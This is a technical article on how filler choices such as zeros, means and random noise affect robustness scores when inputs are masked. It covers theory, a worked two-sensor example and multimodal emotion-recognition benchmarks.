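# Zero-Filling and Noise-Filling of Missing Inputs in Robustness Evaluation

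## Missing inputs, fillers and robustness scores

Deployed machine-learning models often lose part of their input, for example when a microphone cuts out or a face leaves the camera's view. To test how well a model handles this, evaluators hide some of the inputs in a test set and compare the model's results with those on complete data. A robustness score summarises how much performance remains. Much of this work concerns multimodal models, which combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as text, audio and video.

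Hiding an input nearly always means replacing it with something else, called the filler. Evaluators usually use zeros, which amount to black pixels in an image or silence in a recording, but some use random noise, an average or a special token. Both the loss of the original input and the filler affect the model's output, and a single score combines the two effects.

### Why a model cannot take a gap

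Most trained models take a fixed list of inputs. A network whose first layer multiplies eighteen sensor readings by eighteen weights needs eighteen numbers, and no number stands for a missing reading. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for images. A convolutional network slides small filters across a grid of pixels and needs that grid unbroken, so it cannot skip a missing region.

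An evaluator wants a function that depends only on the surviving inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of methods that delete inputs to see which ones matter, calls this a subset function. If S is the set of inputs kept, F(x, S) must equal F(z, S) whenever x and z agree on S. Fillers are ways to build such a function from an ordinary model. Blurring part of a photograph does not qualify, though it looks like removal, because the output still depends on the pixels that were blurred, and a large shape such as a mountain remains visible.

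A few models accept missing values without a filler. *Imputation for prediction* (2024) describes how XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can send examples with a missing value left, right or into their own leaf at each split. *Benchmarking missing-values approaches for predictive models on health databases* (2022) found that trees with built-in support for missing values predicted better than models that filled the gaps first, and needed much less computation. However, *To impute or not to impute* (2025) points out that XGBoost's linear mode treats every missing value as zero, so users who think they have left a gap have actually zero-filled it.

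### The fillers

A zero-filled input adds nothing to the sum in the first layer, because any weight times zero is zero. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) gives this as the method's appeal, and its main drawback as the bias that zeros introduce, since few variables average zero. Jain and colleagues add that zero is neutral only for very simple models. If a network has additive bias terms, or the evaluator masks only part of the input, a black (zero) fill is as arbitrary as any other colour. Zero-filling also keeps nothing of the original value and makes a missing reading look the same as a real zero. In the video clips that Kong, Yao and colleagues (2026) used to test sentiment models in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, an all-zero vector could mean natural silence, no face in view or a missing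 span.

Mean-fill replaces a missing value with the variable's training average. This keeps the variable's typical level but removes everything particular to the example. In standardised data, mean-fill is the same as zero-fill, because standardising replaces x by (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the training mean and σ the standard deviation, so the mean becomes zero. Kong and colleagues warn that, without a record of what is missing, the model then treats a missing face as an average one. A paper would call it "zero-filling" whether the zero was written before or after standardising, but the model receives different inputs. For a thermometer with mean 20 and standard deviation 5, a zero written after standardising represents an ordinary 20 degrees, while a zero written before it becomes −4, a reading four standard deviations below the mean.

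Forward-fill replaces missing values with the last valid reading and suits data that arrive in time order. It hides any change after that reading, so a failed sensor looks like one with a steady signal.

Noise-fill replaces missing inputs with random values. Values drawn from a suitable distribution keep the overall range of the data but destroy its smoothness and any relation between neighbouring values. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that noise and constant colours trigger odd responses in image networks more easily than blur does, because they introduce sharp contrasts.

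An evaluator can fill a missing input with **a value from another example**, which statisticians call hot-deck filling. Each value is realistic by itself but may not fit the remaining inputs. For example, a smiling face may be paired with a stranger's angry voice. The evaluator can avoid this mismatch by drawing only values that are plausible given the remaining inputs, but it is disputed whether this is an improvement. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes an objection from causality theory that removing a feature should break its link with the rest of the input, and a filler chosen to match the rest restores that link.

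**A learned token** is a vector that the model learns during training to represent "missing". Kong and colleagues use one. It keeps the position of the gap and cannot be confused with silence or an average face, but it can be used only with a model that was trained with it.

**Dropping the token.** A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes each as a separate token that includes its position. Jain and colleagues leave out the tokens for the removed region, so the rest of the image is unchanged and the model receives no false input.

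However, even deleting an input is not always neutral. *What made you do this?* (2018) compared ways of masking a randomly chosen word for a text model. Over 10,000 trials, replacing the word with the average of all word vectors or with a word vector drawn from the data barely shifted the prediction on average (about −0.0007 for both), though the spread was slightly wider for the drawn vector. Using a zero vector, using the padding token and deleting the word all produced larger shifts, so for this model, substituting the average vector was more neutral than deleting the word.

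### The masking formula

Apart from dropping tokens, which shortens the input, all these operations fit one formula:

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·f

Here x is the original input, f is the filler and m is the mask, a list with 1 for every value kept and 0 for every value removed. Suppose x is (7, 3, 5) and m is (1, 0, 1). Zero-fill gives (7, 0, 5). If the training mean of the second value is 4, mean-fill gives (7, 4, 5). Noise-fill with a random draw of 9 gives (7, 9, 5).

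Additive noise, x + e, is a different operation from noise-filling, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve random numbers. Adding noise of 0.5 changes a reading of 3 to 3.5, and the model can still use most of the reading, whereas noise-filling removes the 3 entirely. Fong and Vedaldi write the formula for a constant colour and for Gaussian noise, and they let m range from 0 to 1. At m = 0.5, half of the original pixel value remains, so only m = 0 counts as removal.

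Performance on x′ therefore depends on both m and f, and is best written P(m, f). Related work that replaces internal parts of a transformer instead of its inputs shows how strongly f can matter. In one experiment, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts identified as necessary for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros, 5 per cent with mean values and 3 per cent with values from a different input. The opposite test replaced only the identified parts, and its results differed by at most seven points across the three fillers.

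Yet many results appear under a heading that describes only the mask: the missing rate. *CyIN* (2026), a method for incomplete multimodal data, defines it as

MR = 1 − (modalities present, summed over all examples) / (N × U)

for N examples with U modalities each. Ten clips with text, audio and video have 30 slots; if 12 are empty, the rate is 0.4. The formula does not record which modalities went, and f does not appear in it at all. Reporting on naturally missing data is often thinner still. *To impute or not to impute* cites a review of 152 clinical prediction studies in which 56 gave no information on missing data of any kind.

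### Two kinds of robustness score

One common score divides performance under masking by clean performance. A model with 80 per cent accuracy on complete data and 60 per cent under masking scores 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For error measures, the ratio is inverted. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, tested models that forecast the electric current in a fusion plasma, divided the clean error by the error under each simulated failure, and averaged the results. With a clean error of 0.40 and errors of 0.80 and 0.50 under two failures, the score is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. Gupta describes the score as falling linearly with degradation, but it is inversely proportional to the error under failure, so an error twice the clean error gives 0.5 and one four times as large gives 0.25. The definition includes only zero-fill failures, so readers at least know which filler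 was used.

The other score averages performance over a range of missing rates. *Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition from Incomplete Modalities* (Miyoshi, Otani and Okafuji, 2026) tests at eleven rates from 0 to 1 and reports the area under the resulting line. Suppose accuracy is 0.80 at a rate of 0, 0.70 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 1. The plain average is 0.667. The area under the straight lines joining the points is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.675.

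Both scores can be high for a model that ignores its input. A model that gives the same answer to every input performs equally well with or without masking, so its ratio is a perfect 1.0. *Senti-iFusion* (2025) reports a case close to this, in which Self-MM, an established sentiment model, labelled most clips weakly negative at a missing rate of 0.9 and so reached "deceptively high accuracy". An average over missing rates would give that figure the same weight as the others. Measures that give each class equal weight, such as macro-F1, reveal the problem. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall within each class, then averages over the classes. For the model of Kong and colleagues, it fell from 0.655 on clean input to 0.148 with all three modalities missing.

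### When a score is inflated

A score is inflated relative to a stated real failure if the model does better with the test's filler than it would in that failure, and deflated if it does worse. A claim that a score is inflated or deflated therefore has to name the failure. Some microphones deliver a run of zeros when they lose their connection, and a zero-fill test on the raw signal reproduces that failure exactly. If the failure is a loose cable that hums, the same test score may be too high or too low. When two fillers give different scores, the choice of filler matters, but the difference doesn't show which score is closer to the one the model would get in the real failure.

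In Kong and colleagues' system, a network first turns text into vectors called encoded features, and the standard test masks a span of those vectors. Because the network uses the context of each word, the surviving vectors can still carry traces of the masked ones. The team therefore deleted the corresponding text before encoding and ran the test again on the validation data. Macro-F1 fell from 0.6394 to 0.6065, so the standard test's score is about 0.03 too high for a failure in which the words never arrive.

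### The three choices in every protocol

An evaluator has to decide which inputs to remove, what to replace them with, and whether the model should be trained with that filler. Recent studies differ on all three.

| Study | What goes | What replaces it | Same filler in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Scattered readings, whole channels or stretches of time | Zeros; also the mean or the last valid reading | No, clean data only |
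| Miyoshi and colleagues | Random frames, in every combination of modalities | Zero vectors | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | A random share of each modality, from 0 to 0.9 | An unknown-word marker for text, zero vectors for audio and video | Yes |
| Kong and colleagues | One continuous span in each damaged modality | A learned vector | Yes |

*Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction* (Choi, Joe and colleagues, 2026), in the third row, uses a single missing rate that covers two different fillers.

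How an evaluator chooses which inputs to remove also determines how the gaps relate to the data. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) sets out the statistician Donald Rubin's taxonomy of missing data, which has three classes. Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to any value, recorded or not. They are missing at random when the chance depends only on values that are still visible, and missing not at random when it depends on the missing values themselves. Informative missingness is a separate idea, and means that whether a value is missing is statistically related to the answer, as when doctors order a test only for patients they already suspect are ill. An evaluator who draws masks from a random number generator makes values missing completely at random, however they go missing in real use.

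Miyoshi and colleagues defend zero vectors as a widely adopted way to simulate missing observations, for instance after a sensor failure. How well zeros simulate such a failure depends on what the failed sensor outputs.

Sperrin and colleagues, cited in the dementia study, argue that a prediction model should perform well on the incomplete data it will meet in use, which favours training it with the same kind of gaps. One way to do this is modality dropout, which removes whole modalities at random during training. But *Explaining by Removing* notes that a model trained this way learns to recognise zeros as missing values instead of reading them as values, so a good score under zero-fill does not extend to failures that produce anything else.

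Whether a model was trained with the filler can greatly affect its score. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then replaced every image with a null input at test time. Models of the same design that had received the null input throughout training did better in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was largest for a model that judges whether a sentence fits a picture. Its F1 score was 86.64 with the picture and 66.35 when the null input first appeared at test time, compared with 81.85 for the model trained with the null input. The second model also never learned to depend on pictures, and Sui and colleagues attribute the gap to links between modalities that form in training. But they also trained a version on both complete and null-image inputs. Without the picture, it scored 13.57 points higher than the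 first model, recovering about two thirds of the 20-point drop. With the picture, it scored only 0.94 points lower than the first model.

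## A worked example with two sensors

A small example shows how much a score can depend on the filler. Suppose a model has to predict a label that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, using two sensors that also read +1 or −1. Sensor A matches the label 90 per cent of the time and sensor B 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, A is more likely to be right, so a model does best by always following A, which scores 90 per cent.

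Then A fails. B still works, so the model can still score 70 per cent if it switches to B. Whether it switches depends on what the evaluator substitutes for A's missing input.

### Training with modality dropout

Suppose the developers used modality dropout and set A to 0 in a random share of the training examples. A working sensor never reads 0, and in those examples only B is related to the label. The model therefore learns to follow A when A reads +1 or −1, and to follow B when A reads 0. It scores 70 per cent under zero-fill. If the evaluator instead replaces A with +1 or −1 at random, the model follows the random value and scores 50 per cent. Dividing by the clean score gives 0.78 for zero-fill and 0.56 for random replacement, although both tests remove the same information from the same model.

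*ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) used an early version of this training for a network that recognises gestures from video, body-pose data and sound, setting each modality to zero with a probability of 10 per cent. Ordinary dropout switches off individual units and rescales activations to keep their expected size. For whole modalities, the convention is to zero them without rescaling, according to *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation* (2026). Some developers also keep at least one modality in every example, as *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) does for a model that diagnoses engine faults in heavy vehicles.

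When body-pose data were missing, the gesture network's accuracy was 38.41 per cent without ModDrop training and 92.82 per cent with it. When Neverova's team instead applied 50 per cent pepper noise to the same channel, ModDrop raised accuracy only from 93.31 to 94.28 per cent. Pepper noise normally blanks randomly chosen values and leaves the rest unchanged, so this test was much milder than noise-fill and left little room for improvement. The result doesn't show how accurate the network would have been with random values in place of the whole channel.

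### Zero-filling a model that has never seen a gap

The gap between 70 and 50 per cent does not depend on modality dropout. When independent voters have known accuracies, the best way to combine them is to give each a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace this rule to work by Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. For the two sensors, the weights are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the model computes

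score = 2.20 A + 0.85 B

and predicts the sign of the result. A always outweighs B, which gives 90 per cent on complete data. If A is 0, only 0.85 B remains, so the model follows B and scores 70 per cent. If A is random, the model follows A and scores 50 per cent.

A developer could estimate these weights from complete data alone. The model has no rule for missing values, and a zero adds nothing to its sum. This is a neutral zero, whereas the model trained with modality dropout has learned zero as a cue. The two models score the same in both tests but can differ with other fillers. If the evaluator writes 0.1 instead of 0, the log-odds model still follows B, because 0.22 is smaller than 0.85. The other model's training did not include 0.1, so its response could be anything.

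The log-odds model also gives a probability for each answer. Under zero-fill, that probability is 70 per cent, which matches the model's accuracy. Under noise-fill, it averages 87 per cent, but the model is right only half the time.

The result also depends on the kind of noise. If the evaluator draws A from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, some draws are too small to outweigh B, and accuracy is 56 per cent. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost all of them are too small, and accuracy returns to about 70 per cent. A paper that reports only "random noise" omits a detail that could change this model's score by 20 points.

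Zero is neutral here partly because the sensors' errors are independent. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) construct a case where this fails. In a version with simple numbers, X₁ is standard normal, X₂ = −3X₁ + e, and Y = 3X₁ + X₂ + u, where e and u are independent noise with variance 1. The best weights on complete data are 3 and 1. The X₁ terms in Y cancel, leaving e + u, so always guessing the mean of Y gives a squared error of 2. If X₁ is zero-filled, the model predicts X₂ and its squared error is 10. Zero is the mean of X₁ and adds nothing to the sum, but the model's squared error is still five times that of a constant guess, because the weight on X₂ is right only when X₁ is there to offset it.

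A good zero-fill score from a model trained on complete data is hard to interpret. *Dual-Stream Cross-Modal Representation Learning via Residual Semantic Decorrelation* (2025) reports a zero-fill test in which such a model had a 50 per cent chance of losing one modality. Its AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell by 2.9 points, while a simpler model's fell by 4.7. The paper attributes the smaller drop to its model's design. That may be right, but a test that uses only zeros cannot show whether the model made better use of the remaining inputs or reacted less to the zeros.

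### Recording the same sensor as 0 and 1

Many systems would record A's two readings as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1. This loses no information, and the log-odds model can be rewritten to give exactly the same predictions on complete data. With a for the recoded reading, A = 2a − 1, so

score = 4.39 a − 2.20 + 0.85 B.

Now zero-fill gives −2.20 + 0.85 B, which is negative for every value of B, so the model always predicts −1 and scores 50 per cent. The zero still adds nothing to the sum, but the constant −2.20 remains, so a = 0 has the same effect as a real reading that points to −1. Mean-fill would replace the missing value with 0.5, which cancels the constant and restores the score to 70 per cent.

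Modality dropout may not help with this coding. Suppose the developers set A to 0 in 20 per cent of training examples. The model then receives zeros from both failures and real negative readings, with no way to distinguish them. About 77 per cent of the training examples with a = 0 have the label −1, so predicting −1 is still more accurate on them than following B. When A fails completely, the model scores 50 per cent, the same as without modality dropout. Following B at zero becomes more accurate in training only if A is missing from more than a third of the examples, and accuracy on complete data then drops to 80 per cent.

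### The price of tolerating noise

A model that ignores A and always follows B gets full marks for robustness under every filler.

| Model | Complete data | A zero-filled | A noise-filled | Ratio, zero-fill | Ratio, noise-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with modality dropout, A is ±1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Log-odds, A is ±1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Log-odds, A is 0 or 1 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
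| Always follows B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Noise-fill here means a random draw from A's two ordinary values. The model in the last row is never right more than 70 per cent of the time. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often A fails. If A turns into noise in a share q of cases, a model that follows A is right in 0.9(1 − q) + 0.5q of all cases, or 0.9 − 0.4q. This is above 0.7 as long as q is below one half. If A fails in one case in ten, following A gives 86 per cent, so the model with the perfect ratio is 16 points worse.

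*A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, by Dai, Chen and colleagues, tested systems that transcribe noisy Mandarin speech with the help of lip video. Missing frames were filled with zeros in both training and testing. A system trained on complete data got 21.14 per cent of characters wrong with the video and 26.65 per cent without it. When every training example had missing frames, the errors were 23.26 and 25.91 per cent. The ratio of clean error to error without video improved from 0.79 to 0.90, mostly because the clean result got worse. An audio-only system got 25.13 per cent of characters wrong, fewer than either of the other systems without video, and its ratio was 1 because it never uses video.

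In the same experiments, a system trained with missing frames in only half of the examples had errors of 21.72 per cent with video and 25.64 per cent without. Both are lower than for the system that had missing frames in every example, but the ratio is 0.85, which is worse than the other system's 0.90. Ranking by ratio would put the system that makes more errors in both conditions first. Dai and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier robustness measure for neglecting absolute performance.

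Modality dropout can lower performance by less than this. *AffectVerse* (2026) reports that, for a model of human emotion, dropping modalities 30 per cent of the time cut the gap between performance on complete and incomplete input from 5.12 to 0.66 per cent, but lowered performance on complete input by 1.95 per cent. A dropout rate of 15 per cent lowered it by only 0.57 per cent and still closed 63 per cent of the gap.

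### Flagged and unflagged failures

A failure is flagged if the model can recognise it from its input, and unflagged if the failed sensor's output looks like an ordinary reading. Coding theory has a similar distinction between an erasure, where the receiver knows which symbol is lost, and an error, where the receiver gets a wrong symbol with no indication that it is wrong. Erasures are easier to repair. If a message has an extra bit that makes its number of ones even, the receiver can restore a single erased bit, but it cannot tell which bit was flipped if there is a single error.

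In the example, zero-filling a ±1 sensor tests a flagged failure. Replacing its reading with a random ±1 tests an unflagged failure, as does zero-filling the recoded sensor, since 0 is one of that sensor's normal readings. The kind of failure a test covers therefore depends on the sensor's normal readings as well as the filler. Noise can also flag a failure when it continues over many readings. One random ±1 looks like any other reading, but a long run of them from a sensor that normally changes slowly would stand out, and a model could learn to ignore it.

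Both kinds occur in practice. The vehicle model in *When More Modalities Hurt* zeroes the branch for any data source that a vehicle is known to lack. By contrast, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the position of everything a sensor detects while the sensor "still appears healthy". It also lists frozen camera frames and delayed data, which a zero-fill test would not imitate.

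A zero in a medical record can hide missing data. Zhou and colleagues found that a regional healthcare provider's records marked only 40.5 per cent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Other data put the true share in the region between 75.7 and 90.3 per cent. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, so a zero could mean either "not vaccinated" or "not reported". If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the meaning of a zero would change immediately.

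Giving the model the mask as an extra input removes this ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues proved that the best predictor then stays the same when the rate of missing data changes, provided that gaps occur at random or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. In the two-sensor case, the best rule with a mask is to use A when it is present and B otherwise, however often A fails. Without the mask, the best rule changes from using A to using B once A fails more than half the time.

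A system can also try to create the flag itself. *M3F-UAV* (2026), a sensing model for low-flying drones, uses a separate network to classify each modality as normal or failed, and removes the failed ones before combining the rest. This detector learned from simulated failures, so how well it works in practice depends on how closely real failures resemble them.

### Why a constant filler can be enough

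Statisticians have long criticised mean-fill for distorting the data, for example by weakening correlations. For prediction, however, constant fillers have a good theoretical defence. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, considered an input X₁ that is sometimes missing and a constant α that replaces it in both training and test data. If X₁ is continuous, a real reading has zero probability of being exactly α. Seeing α therefore tells the model that X₁ is missing, and a flexible learner can fit a separate prediction for that case:

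- if x₁ = α, predict the average of Y given the other inputs and the fact that X₁ is missing;
- if x₁ ≠ α, predict the average of Y given all the inputs and the fact that X₁ is present.

This is the best possible prediction from incomplete data, and the learner reaches it as the training data grows without limit, whatever the choice of α. *MMAudio* (2024) gives some practical support. It trained a model to generate sound for video, filled missing modalities in the training data with either zeros or learned vectors, and found no significant difference in the results. *missForestPredict* (2024) suggests that decision trees could use the constant by splitting just below and just above it, but does not prove that they do.

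Josse and colleagues assume that X₁ is missing at random in Rubin's sense. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) removes that condition and extends the result to almost all smooth filling methods, including ones that use the other inputs. The proof builds on a geometric idea. With three inputs, complete examples fill a three-dimensional space. After filling, examples with one missing value lie on a surface, those with two lie on a curve, and those with all three missing share one point. For almost all filling methods, the surfaces for different patterns of missing values overlap so little that a learner can tell which pattern nearly every example came from.

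The guarantee requires, among other conditions, that the filler be the same in training and in use. Josse and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using an input X spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome Y equal to X² plus noise. When X is missing, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. A model trained on complete data and given the mean of X at test time predicts (1/2)², or 1/4. Noise-filling a model trained on zeros breaks the same condition, because the constant that marks a missing input never appears. The two-sensor model trained with modality dropout makes the best possible use of B under zero-fill, but the theorem does not cover its 50 per cent result under noise.

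The inputs must also be continuous. Discrete inputs need an extra category for "missing". Zero can be that category when A is ±1, but when A is 0 or 1, zero is already a real reading.

The learner must also be flexible and have enough data. Le Morvan and colleagues point out that the function it has to learn may jump abruptly and take very many examples to approximate. Even if Y is a linear function of d inputs, filling gaps with a constant can split the best predictor into 2^d linear pieces, or 1,024 for ten inputs, which a single linear model cannot represent. The resulting error may still be small. In *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (2023), Ayme, Boyer and colleagues proved that when values go missing completely at random, zero-filling acts much like ridge regression, a method that shrinks a model's weights, and that the bias vanishes as the number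 of inputs grows. In *Random features models* (2024), the same team found that constant fillers also remain useful with very few inputs.

In *Knockout*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the theory to advise on choosing the constant for a form of modality dropout. Their argument requires a filler outside the input's normal range and training masks that are independent of both the inputs and the label. For a single input scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they recommend −1. For a single standardised input, they recommend 10 or −10, since 0 is its average value. For images and long feature vectors, they recommend all zeros or the mean, because extreme values can make training unstable and an all-zero vector is already very unusual. A vector of 1,000 independent standardised values typically lies about √1,000, or 32, units from the origin, so practically no real example comes near all zeros,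 and a model can easily distinguish the filler from real data.

In their experiments, zero-filling did not always work better when the model had learned to treat the zeros as a cue. They compared their method with a model trained on complete data, using both to detect prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan and zero-filling the features of missing scans for both. With only T2-weighted scans available, their method had an F1 of 0.639 and the other model 0.432. With only ADC scans, which map how water diffuses through tissue, the other model did better, with an F1 of 0.687 against 0.601 for their method.

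## Emotion recognition models tested with zeros and with noise

The two-sensor example suggests that a model can do well with zeros and badly with noise, although both remove the same information. The most direct comparison on real data comes from Miyoshi and colleagues, who ran fifteen emotion recognition models on clips with missing frames, filling the gaps with zeros in some tests and with random noise in others. Their paper, presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026, contains the zero results for scattered gaps. The noise results are in a separate document by Miyoshi, Otani and Okafuji, *Supplementary Material*, so a reader has to compare tables from both documents to see how the filler affects the results.

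### The set-up

The team used two datasets. CMU-MOSEI has 22,856 video clips, which annotators scored from −3 (strongly negative) to +3 (strongly positive). MELD has 13,708 utterances from conversations, each labelled with one of seven emotions. Every model received the same encoded features for text, sound and faces. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2024) had released these features in *MERBench* so that researchers could compare models fairly. The text vectors came from Baichuan-13B, a large language model.

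Nine of the fifteen models were built for complete input and trained on it. The other six were built for incomplete input and trained with zeros in randomly chosen frames. None of the fifteen was trained with noise-fill. At test time, the missing frames were either scattered at random or consecutive, and were replaced with either zero vectors or values drawn from a normal distribution. The team applied each of these four settings to every combination of text, audio and video, at missing rates from 0 to 1, excluding only the case where no input remained. Each result is the area under the line of scores plotted against missing rate, averaged over five training runs.

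Miyoshi and colleagues cite earlier work to support their use of zeros, but part of that work treated text differently. In *Efficient Multimodal Transformer with Dual-Level Feature Restoration for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Lian and colleagues (2022) used zero vectors only for missing audio and video. They replaced missing words with an unknown-word token before encoding. Their model, EMT-DLFR, is one of the fifteen that Miyoshi and colleagues tested, and in those tests it received zeros among the encoded text vectors.

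### How the ranking changes

The table gives two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSEI, or how often a model correctly labels a clip as positive or negative. The missing inputs are scattered and occur in all three modalities.

| Model | Built for | Complete input | Zeros | Noise | Change from zeros to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQF | Incomplete input | 86.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 0.0 |
| CorrKD | Incomplete input | 86.5 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 0.0 |
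| LMF | Complete input | 86.6 | 83.0 | 78.9 | −4.1 |
| MCTN | Complete input | 85.8 | 82.1 | 82.2 | +0.1 |
| TFR-Net | Incomplete input | 85.1 | 81.9 | 64.0 | −17.9 |
| EMT-DLFR | Incomplete input | 84.0 | 81.5 | 81.0 | −0.5 |
| UMDF | Incomplete input | 84.4 | 81.1 | 79.3 | −1.8 |
| MISA | Complete input | 84.7 | 81.0 | 68.1 | −12.9 |
| MFN | Complete input | 83.7 | 80.3 | 76.6 | −3.7 |
| MFM | Complete input | 82.4 | 80.0 | 75.3 | −4.7 |
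| Graph-MFN | Complete input | 84.5 | 79.9 | 76.7 | −3.2 |
| TFN | Complete input | 83.5 | 78.5 | 76.2 | −2.3 |
| DMD | Complete input | 86.7 | 78.3 | 76.2 | −2.1 |
| MulT | Complete input | 86.6 | 77.1 | 70.7 | −6.4 |
| DiCMoR | Incomplete input | 79.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 | −0.9 |

TFR-Net drops from fifth place with zeros to last with noise. MISA drops from eighth to fourteenth, while DiCMoR climbs from last to eleventh because its score falls so little. Only the top two models, DQF (Miyoshi and colleagues' own) and CorrKD, keep their places. MISA and UMDF are nearly tied with zeros, at 81.0 and 81.1 per cent, but UMDF is 11 points ahead with noise.

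These drops are larger than they look, because a model that calls every clip positive still scores 62.85 per cent on this dataset. Several models fell to this accuracy when Zhang, Wang and Yu (2024) removed the text completely in *Towards Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data*. The useful range therefore runs from about 63 to 87 per cent, and TFR-Net under noise is one point above the bottom. The seven-class range is narrower, since giving every clip the most common label scores about 41 per cent and the best model reaches 55.6 per cent on complete input.

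Zhang and colleagues call this defaulting to the most common answer "lazy behavior". It can also be hard to see in F1 scores. With the text removed, MISA and Zhang's own model, LNLN, both had an accuracy of 62.85 per cent, but their F1 scores were 48.51 and 77.19. A model that labels every clip positive could get either F1 score. Its precision is 0.6285 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for the positive class is 2 × 0.6285/1.6285 = 0.772. Weighting each class's F1 by its share of the clips, with zero for the negative class, gives 0.6285 × 0.772 = 0.485. The 29-point difference between the two models therefore seems to come from how F1 was calculated.

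### Noise in text, audio and video

Most of the drop in scores comes from noise in the text. When only the text frames contain noise, MISA scores 68.0 per cent, MulT 70.7 and TFR-Net 64.0. Adding noise to the audio and video changes each score by at most 0.1 points.

Noise in the audio alone lowers two-class accuracy by at most 0.7 points compared with zeros, and twelve of the fifteen models stay within 0.3 points. Zeros in the audio also do little harm, which suggests that these models make little use of sound. Other work also finds that text matters most. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MISA's seven-class accuracy was 51.67 per cent without audio and video, and 30.93 per cent without text. In *Analyzing Modality Robustness in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2022) removed one modality at a time from MISA on a smaller dataset, CMU-MOSI, and only the loss of text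 caused a significant drop.

There is some evidence that text matters less for newer models. *Rethinking Modality Reliability in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Observations* (2026) also treats language as the dominant modality, but its model reaches an F1 of 84.47 per cent on CMU-MOSI from video and audio alone.

Noise in a modality can lower a model's accuracy even when the model hardly needs that modality. MulT's seven-class accuracy is 53.8 per cent on complete input and 53.6 per cent with zeros in the video, so the other inputs are enough for almost full performance. With noise in the video, accuracy falls to 48.7 per cent. Both tests remove the same information, so the extra drop of 4.9 points must come from the noise. TFR-Net shows a similar pattern, with 51.2 per cent on complete input, 51.4 with zeros in the video and 48.0 with noise.

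MulT's design is one possible explanation, though the experiments do not test it. Its attention mechanism gives each frame a score s and a weight proportional to eˢ, then adds up the weighted frames. Ignoring constant terms, a zero vector scores 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so its only effect is to reduce the other frames' weights. A noise vector can score high by chance. If ordinary frames score 1 and a noise frame scores 5, their weights are in the ratio 2.7 to 148, so the noise frame gets more than fifty times the weight of an ordinary frame.

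### TFR-Net's outputs

TFR-Net's result under noise looks more like a fault in its output than a gradual loss of accuracy. Its average error on the scale from −3 to +3 rises from about 0.60 with zeros to 3.35 with noise. Its scores are also almost the same in all eight noise tests that include text, which cover scattered and consecutive gaps in four combinations of modalities. In each test, two-class accuracy is 64.0 per cent, seven-class accuracy is 41.9 per cent, and the error is between 3.31 and 3.36. The scores would probably vary more if the model were still using the remaining words.

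The averaging formula makes it possible to work out roughly what happened at the individual missing rates. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (2025) writes it out as a sum of trapezoids. For eleven equally spaced rates, with v₀ the result on complete input and v₁₀ the result at a rate of 1, it becomes

score = 0.1 × (v₀/2 + v₁ + v₂ + … + v₉ + v₁₀/2)

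If TFR-Net scores its normal 85.1 per cent on complete input and 62.85 per cent (the score for labelling every clip positive) at every noise rate above zero, its average is 0.1 × (42.55 + 9.5 × 62.85) = 64.0, as reported. The same calculation for seven classes, with 51.2 per cent on complete input and 41.4 per cent at the other rates, gives the reported 41.9. Noise in one text frame in ten therefore seems to have been enough to make TFR-Net give nearly every clip the same label.

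The error figures also imply that some of TFR-Net's outputs are far outside the range from −3 to +3. For the error to average 3.35, it must be about 3.5 at the other rates. With 41 per cent of the labels right, the average error would be below 3 even if every wrong output were at the far end of the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models that gave nearly every clip the same label had errors of only about 0.83.

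Miyoshi and colleagues do not discuss this result. TFR-Net's training may be partly responsible, since the model learns to reconstruct missing features. Sun and colleagues warned that it "may find a shortcut" in this task without learning what the features mean. A model that learned to identify missing features by their zeros would not recognize those filled with noise. But EMT-DLFR is also trained this way and loses only half a point, so reconstruction cannot be the whole explanation.

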